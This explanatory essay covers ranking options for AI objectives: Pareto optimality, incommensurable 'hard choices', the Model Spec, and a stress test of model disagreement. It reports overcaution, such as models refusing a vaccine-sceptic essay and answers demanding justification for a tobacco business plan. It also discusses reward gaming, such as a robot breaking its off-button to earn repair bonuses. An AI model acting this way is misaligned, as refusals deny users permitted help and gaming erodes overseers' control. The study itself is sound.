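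When optima are exactly tied, a second criterion can decide between them. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) uses one in its proof. Its agent might otherwise rewrite its own reward function into a different but equivalent one, so the proof requires it to choose, among the actions with the highest value, one that leaves the reward function unchanged. The agent loses no value by doing this. Mending the wire does lower the robot's score, so the designer has to make a working button worth more than 0.01 to the robot. A bonus for each repair would reward the robot for breaking the button and mending it again, but a penalty for every minute the button is out of order would not.

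## What if a specification does not rank the options at all?

A weighted sum can determine how long a robot should be willing to wait to save a vase only if someone specifies how many seconds the vase is worth. Some owners could give a number. Others care about both speed and vases but have no rate at which they would trade one for the other. For some pairs of routes, they don't think either route is better or that the two are equally good. As in a tie, the owner has no preference, but the usual remedies for ties don't work here.

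### Two goals at once

Suppose the delivery robot's owner wants short trips and also wants few pedestrians to have to step aside for the robot. The four routes from the first example might then compare as follows:

| Route | Minutes | People who step aside |
|---|---|---|
| Canal path | 12 | 6 |
| High street | 12 | 20 |
| Station road | 13 | 2 |
| Ring road | 19 | 0 |

The canal path and the high street take the same time, but the canal path is better when the second goal is included because it disturbs fewer people. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Every route except the high street is Pareto-optimal, because a robot on any of those three can do better on one goal only by doing worse on the other.

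An owner can rank these three routes by deciding how many minutes to count for each person who steps aside. If that number is w, the canal path totals 12 + 6w minutes, station road 13 + 2w and the ring road 19. The canal path is best when w is below 0.25, station road when w is between 0.25 and 3, and the ring road when w is above 3.

Some Pareto-optimal options are not best under any weight. If station road took 16 minutes and disturbed four people, it would still be Pareto-optimal, but no value of w would make it best, because it would beat the canal path only if w were above 2 and the ring road only if w were below 0.75.

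Pareto optimality is also a weak reason to choose an option. If the fastest route saved one second by forcing 500 people off the pavement, it would be Pareto-optimal, but hardly any owner would want the robot to take it.

### Optimal and maximal options

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) points out that people often have to choose before they have finished judging their options. He distinguishes between optimal and maximal choices. His later lecture *Reason and Justice* (2016) defines an option as optimal if it is "at least as good as every other alternative", and maximal if no alternative is better.

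If two options tie, both are optimal and both are maximal. If neither is better and they aren't equally good, both are maximal but neither is optimal. When every option has a numerical score, the optimal options and the maximal options are always the same, because for any two scores, either they are equal or one is larger.

A finite list of options always has a best entry if every option has a score, but it may not if the options are only partly ranked. As long as the preferences don't run in a circle, a partly ranked list still has at least one maximal entry, meaning one that no other option beats. We can find one by starting anywhere on the list and moving to a better option until there isn't one, which must happen eventually because the list is finite.

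Sen's example is a man called Ashraf, who can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh, where nobody would die, or from killing a thousand people somewhere else, but not both. After reasoning as far as he can, Ashraf may not find either rescue at least as good as the other, although he can still rank many other pairs. For instance, he would rather lose Nineveh than the whole of Syria. Sen argues that Ashraf has made no mistake and can sensibly choose either rescue, since both are maximal.

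A ranking may also be missing only temporarily. Sen recalls Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks because it couldn't work out which was better. One stack was probably larger, and with more time the donkey might have found out which. But eating from either stack was better than starving, so the donkey had good reason to pick one.

Philosophers often call unranked options incommensurable. Sen avoids the word because it suggests that the problem is the lack of a common unit. Someone who loves bananas and hates apples can choose between them without measuring both in the same unit.

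### A test for equality

The small-improvement test checks whether two options could be equally good when someone prefers neither. Suppose the owner compares station road with the ring road and has no preference. Then roadworks end, and the ring road takes 18.5 minutes instead of 19. The owner prefers the faster ring road to the slower one. If the slower one had been exactly as good as station road, the faster one would be better than station road. So if the owner still has no preference between station road and the faster ring road, the original options were not equally good.

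This is why a tie-breaker doesn't solve the problem. Any improvement to one option, however small, breaks a tie, but saving half a minute on the ring road doesn't make this owner prefer it. A designer could add a penalty large enough to make the robot favour one route, but the robot would then act on a preference that the owner doesn't have.

The test rules out equality, but it doesn't show whether a ranking is missing or only knowledge of it. A traveller who doesn't know which of two hotels is quieter may remain undecided after one offers a £1 discount, but a phone call might give them the answer. The classic example of a deeper difficulty is a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. Most philosophers who work on such cases think the choice would have been hard even if he had known all the consequences.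 A minority hold that there is always a correct ranking, and that the student didn't know it.

Picking freely between unranked options can go wrong over several steps. An owner with the 18.5-minute ring road could switch to station road, which is no worse, and then to the 19-minute ring road, which is no worse than station road, and end up with a worse route than the original. A rule against taking any option worse than one already given up prevents this. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that rational agents don't need preferences that a single number can represent. It suggests that AI researchers could represent people's preferences with partial orders, which leave some pairs unranked, or with several numbers for each option.

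### Can an optimiser recognise a hard choice?

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025, revised 2026), the philosopher Kangyu Wang argues that AI agents built as optimisers can't deal with hard choices. He calls a choice hard if its options are incommensurable in the sense above, so a choice between two holiday destinations can be hard even if little depends on it.

He considers the two main ways to optimise for several goals. The first combines them into one score. A self-driving car's planner, for example, may add up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, then choose the path with the best total. Engineers set the weights by testing what works on the road. Because any two totals can be compared, the planner always rates one path better or the two as tied, and can never treat them as incommensurable.

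The second way is to list the Pareto-optimal options. This list mixes hard choices with easy ones, such as the choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. It also mixes them with ties. A basket of three apples and four oranges and a basket of one apple and seven oranges are both Pareto-optimal, whether a shopper finds them equally good or can't rank them. Wang calls this the Identification Problem and derives three difficulties for AI alignment from it.

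- **Blockage.** People may agree that safety and efficiency both matter and also agree that no exact weights are correct. A method that needs exact weights then can't represent what they agree on.
- **Untrustworthiness.** We would be suspicious of a person who found Sartre's student's choice easy, and may feel the same about a machine that makes such decisions for us.
- **Unreliability.** Someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it after long thought. The choice looks the same in the data.

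The last of these is the most serious for reward learning. Suppose owners choose station road half the time and the ring road half the time because they can't rank them. A developer who assumes their choices are Boltzmann-rational will infer equal rewards for the two routes. If the ring road then becomes one second faster, a robot that maximises the inferred reward will always take that road, even though the owners would still choose each route half the time.

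Wang's argument works best for systems like the car's planner, which maximise a score at the moment of decision. It is less clear whether it applies to language models. Developers may train a model with a numerical reward, but the model can still answer "I can't rank these", and the reward can favour that answer. Wang accepts that a model could in principle learn to label hard choices, but doubts that developers could collect suitable data, because few people can reliably say whether they find two options incommensurable or equal, or are just unsure. He also thinks that a model which predicts such labels is only playing the part of someone making a decision. A user who wants an agent to stop and ask before a hard choice may not mind, as long as the labels are accurate.

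Language models often decline to rank options when allowed to. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. When the permitted answers included "equal preference" and "depends", the models gave one of these in 48 to 100 per cent of comparisons. An experiment that only lets the model choose one value or the other records all of these cases as preferences.

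The extra answers also affected how well the models' stated values predicted their choices in moral dilemmas. When Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in every comparison, the rank correlation between its stated values and its choices was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline to rank the abstract values but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When models could decline in both, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few choices were left to produce a stable ranking. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that many models have no clean overall ranking of values. But a model may answer "depends" only because the question lacks detail. They also didn't use the small-improvement test, which could at least have ruled out ties.

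### A jury of weights

Wang's proposed solution to the Identification Problem starts from an idea of the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. An agent could contain several reward models, each with a different permissible set of weights, and treat one option as better only if all the models agree. Suppose the robot's owner thinks it reasonable to count each person who steps aside as one, two or four minutes. The total costs are:

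| Route | 1 minute per person | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal path | 18 | 24 | 36 |
| High street | 32 | 52 | 92 |
| Station road | 15 | 17 | 21 |
| Ring road | 19 | 19 | 19 |

All three models rank station road above the canal path, so the robot can reject the canal path even though it is Pareto-optimal. They rank station road and the ring road differently, so the robot can recognise that this choice is hard. Their rankings still differ if the ring road takes 18.5 minutes, as the small-improvement test requires. All three would rank the ring road above station road only if it took less than 15 minutes.

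Methods that allow for uncertainty about the weights assume that one set is correct but unknown, whereas Wang assumes that several are acceptable. A robot that used such a method to guard against the worst case would compare the highest cost in each row and take the ring road, whose highest cost, 19, is the lowest. It would not detect that the choice was hard.

He offers the proposal as an untested concept and expects it to be slower and more expensive than using one model. It also needs exact limits on the permissible weights. If the owner's highest weight were 2.9 minutes per person instead of four, every model would rank station road first and the choice would count as easy, but at 3.1 it would still count as hard. An owner who can't name one exact weight may not be able to name exact limits either.

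### Is a weighting or a human decision enough?

An engineer might answer that the robot has to take some route, and that any reasonable weight will give it one. The engineer is right as far as acting goes, because if a route is best under one of the weights the owner accepts, no other route beats it under all of them. The robot therefore takes a maximal route, which Sen considers good enough.

The single weight hides that the choice was hard. With w at 2, station road scores two minutes better than the ring road, but the owner cannot tell from that difference that another acceptable weight would reverse the order.

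Somebody also makes the hard choice earlier, when setting the weight. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues (2020) of how to allocate livers from deceased donors in the United States. Sharing organs over longer distances gives very sick patients more equal access across regions, but increases transport time and costs. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies, including one that ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. They identified the Pareto-optimal policies and left the choice among them to policymakers. Each policy ranks all the patients as soon as an organ arrives, so nobody has to deliberate while the organ deteriorates. The people who set the penalty can also explain it in public.

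The philosopher Ruth Chang proposes that a machine should stop at every hard choice and wait for a person to decide. Wang replies that this defeats the purpose of a self-driving car, which may face many such choices on one journey and could become dangerous if it handed them all to the driver. If the person has no preference either, handing over the choice helps only if they can form one by thinking about it, or if it matters who decides.

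Wang calls coming to a preference in this way "resolving" a hard choice. Sartre's student could have tossed a coin, but by deliberating he might have changed what he cared about most. Wang argues that AI agents have a second problem, the Resolution Problem, because no known technology lets them revise their own objectives as people do. Some systems adjust their reward models, but only by procedures that people designed for their own purposes.

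Wang doesn't say developers should try to change this. An agent that can rewrite its objectives may adopt harmful ones, and its decisions would be harder to explain. Some trade-offs may also be for people to make, however capable the agent is. But a random pick breaks the link between an agent's internal state and what it does. If people ever want to hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, which Wang calls "a big 'if'", the agents would have to resolve those choices.

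For the liver policy and the car, weights that people choose openly in advance seem sufficient. Weights that an algorithm infers from people's choices are less satisfactory, because the algorithm can mistake arbitrary picks for evidence of how much of one value people would give up for another.

### Conflicts in written specifications

Companies that train language models write documents describing how the models should behave, and the goals in these documents can conflict. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec describes the company's overall goals as "too broad to dictate specific actions in complex scenarios" (OpenAI, 2025). For example, if a user wants help hurting someone, being as helpful as possible conflicts with preventing harm.

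The Model Spec settles many conflicts by priority. Every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). If a user asks for help making a bomb, a safety rule that no user can override takes priority. But a user's request to be insulted for fun takes priority over a default against abuse. Users can change some defaults, such as tone, implicitly, but they need to give an explicit instruction to override others, such as truthfulness.

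The Model Spec works like a lexicographic order between levels, but relies more on judgement within a level. For agents that act on a user's behalf, it lists considerations such as avoiding irreversible actions, keeping actions in proportion to the task and preventing unpleasant surprises. The model has to balance these against finishing quickly and well, but the list doesn't specify how much weight each should get. An agent that could save an hour by deleting files that are difficult to restore would have to decide for itself whether the time saved justifies deleting them.

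OpenAI expects even more intelligent models to need such guidance, because they often work in areas where "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". It also gives pairs of example answers, one that follows the Model Spec and one that breaks it. When a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the good answer provides the plan and the bad answer first asks for an ethical justification. Each example ranks only two answers, so the model has to generalise to the rest.

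Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is also a set of principles in ordinary language. In Constitutional AI, the training method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to such principles. Later, it evaluates answers to provide the signal for reinforcement learning. If one answer is kinder and another more honest, the model has to favour one or score them equally. Wang concludes that this kind of training settles trade-offs when the reward is constructed, and so doesn't help a model recognise hard choices afterwards.

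### When models disagree

If a specification doesn't say which of two answers is better, models trained on it might choose differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for such gaps by testing where models disagreed. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflicted. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the company's board that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs, with no caveats. After removing near-duplicates, they had over 300,000 scenarios.

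Twelve models answered the scenarios: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and placed the twelve answers on it. The standard deviation of these numbers measures their spread, and the disagreement score is the larger of the standard deviations for the two values. If five models score 6, 6, 3, 1 and 1 on one value and all score about the same as each other on the other value, the disagreement score is about 2.2. Zhang and colleagues counted 1.5 or more as high. Since a standard deviation can't exceed half the range, a high score means that two models must be at least three points apart. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

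They then checked the answers of the five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Three models from different companies read the whole document and judged each answer, and the majority decided. An answer failed if it broke the Model Spec or if its compliance was unclear. The researchers sampled 1,000 scenarios of each kind:

| Scenarios | All five pass | Some pass, some fail | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
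| Random | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 57.1% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

They report that violations are 5 to 13 times as common where models disagree. Both figures are for scenarios where all five OpenAI models fail. The lower figure comes from the table, where the rates were 5.1 and 1.1 per cent. The higher one comes from a separate comparison of scenarios with high and low disagreement among the OpenAI models, where the rates were 9.7 and 0.7 per cent. Scenarios where at least one model fails were about 3.4 times as common under high disagreement as in the random sample.

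Zhang and colleagues argue that if five models give very different answers and all of them fail, the specification is probably at fault, since a clear one should accept at least one of the answers. However, all five models can also fail because they each made a mistake. In some of the paper's examples, a request might be legitimate research or dangerous. Refusing breaks a principle about assuming good intentions, while helping breaks a principle about safety. The order of authority doesn't settle the conflict, because the safety rules don't mention the particular risk.

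In the largest group, 77 per cent, some answers passed and others failed. The judges thought the text separated acceptable from unacceptable answers in these cases, so the more likely explanation is that only some of the models learned the rule in training. The five models differ in size, age and training, and any of these could matter. Differences between companies are even harder to interpret. Claude models more often emphasised ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models more often emphasised efficiency, but the companies use different data as well as different specifications.

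The 17.9 per cent in which all the answers passed could be harmless. In one scenario, a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safe alternatives. Zhang and colleagues see this as a gap in the Model Spec, because it didn't distinguish the more helpful refusals from the rest. A pass-or-fail check can't show whether the Spec's writers considered the two kinds of refusal equally good, couldn't rank them, or forgot to.

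The judges often disagreed too. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 68 to 77 per cent of answers. In one case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it for leaving out established science. Because of such disagreements, the failure rate depends heavily on how the verdicts are combined. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five answers failed 9.7 per cent of the time by majority vote, but 49.4 per cent if one judge's objection was enough.

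Agreement between models doesn't prove that a specification is clear, so a search for disagreement can miss conflicts between its principles. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The refusals fit the Model Spec's principles about factual accuracy, but the judges found that the refusals broke its principles about presenting any point of view and treating no topic as off limits.

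These results concern models from 2024 and 2025 and an early 2025 version of the Model Spec, which OpenAI has since revised. A more direct test would change one passage and train several copies of the same model on each version. If OpenAI added a sentence asking for safe alternatives with every refusal, and copies trained on the new text still differed from each other as much as copies trained on the old text, the missing sentence could not have been the main cause of the differences.
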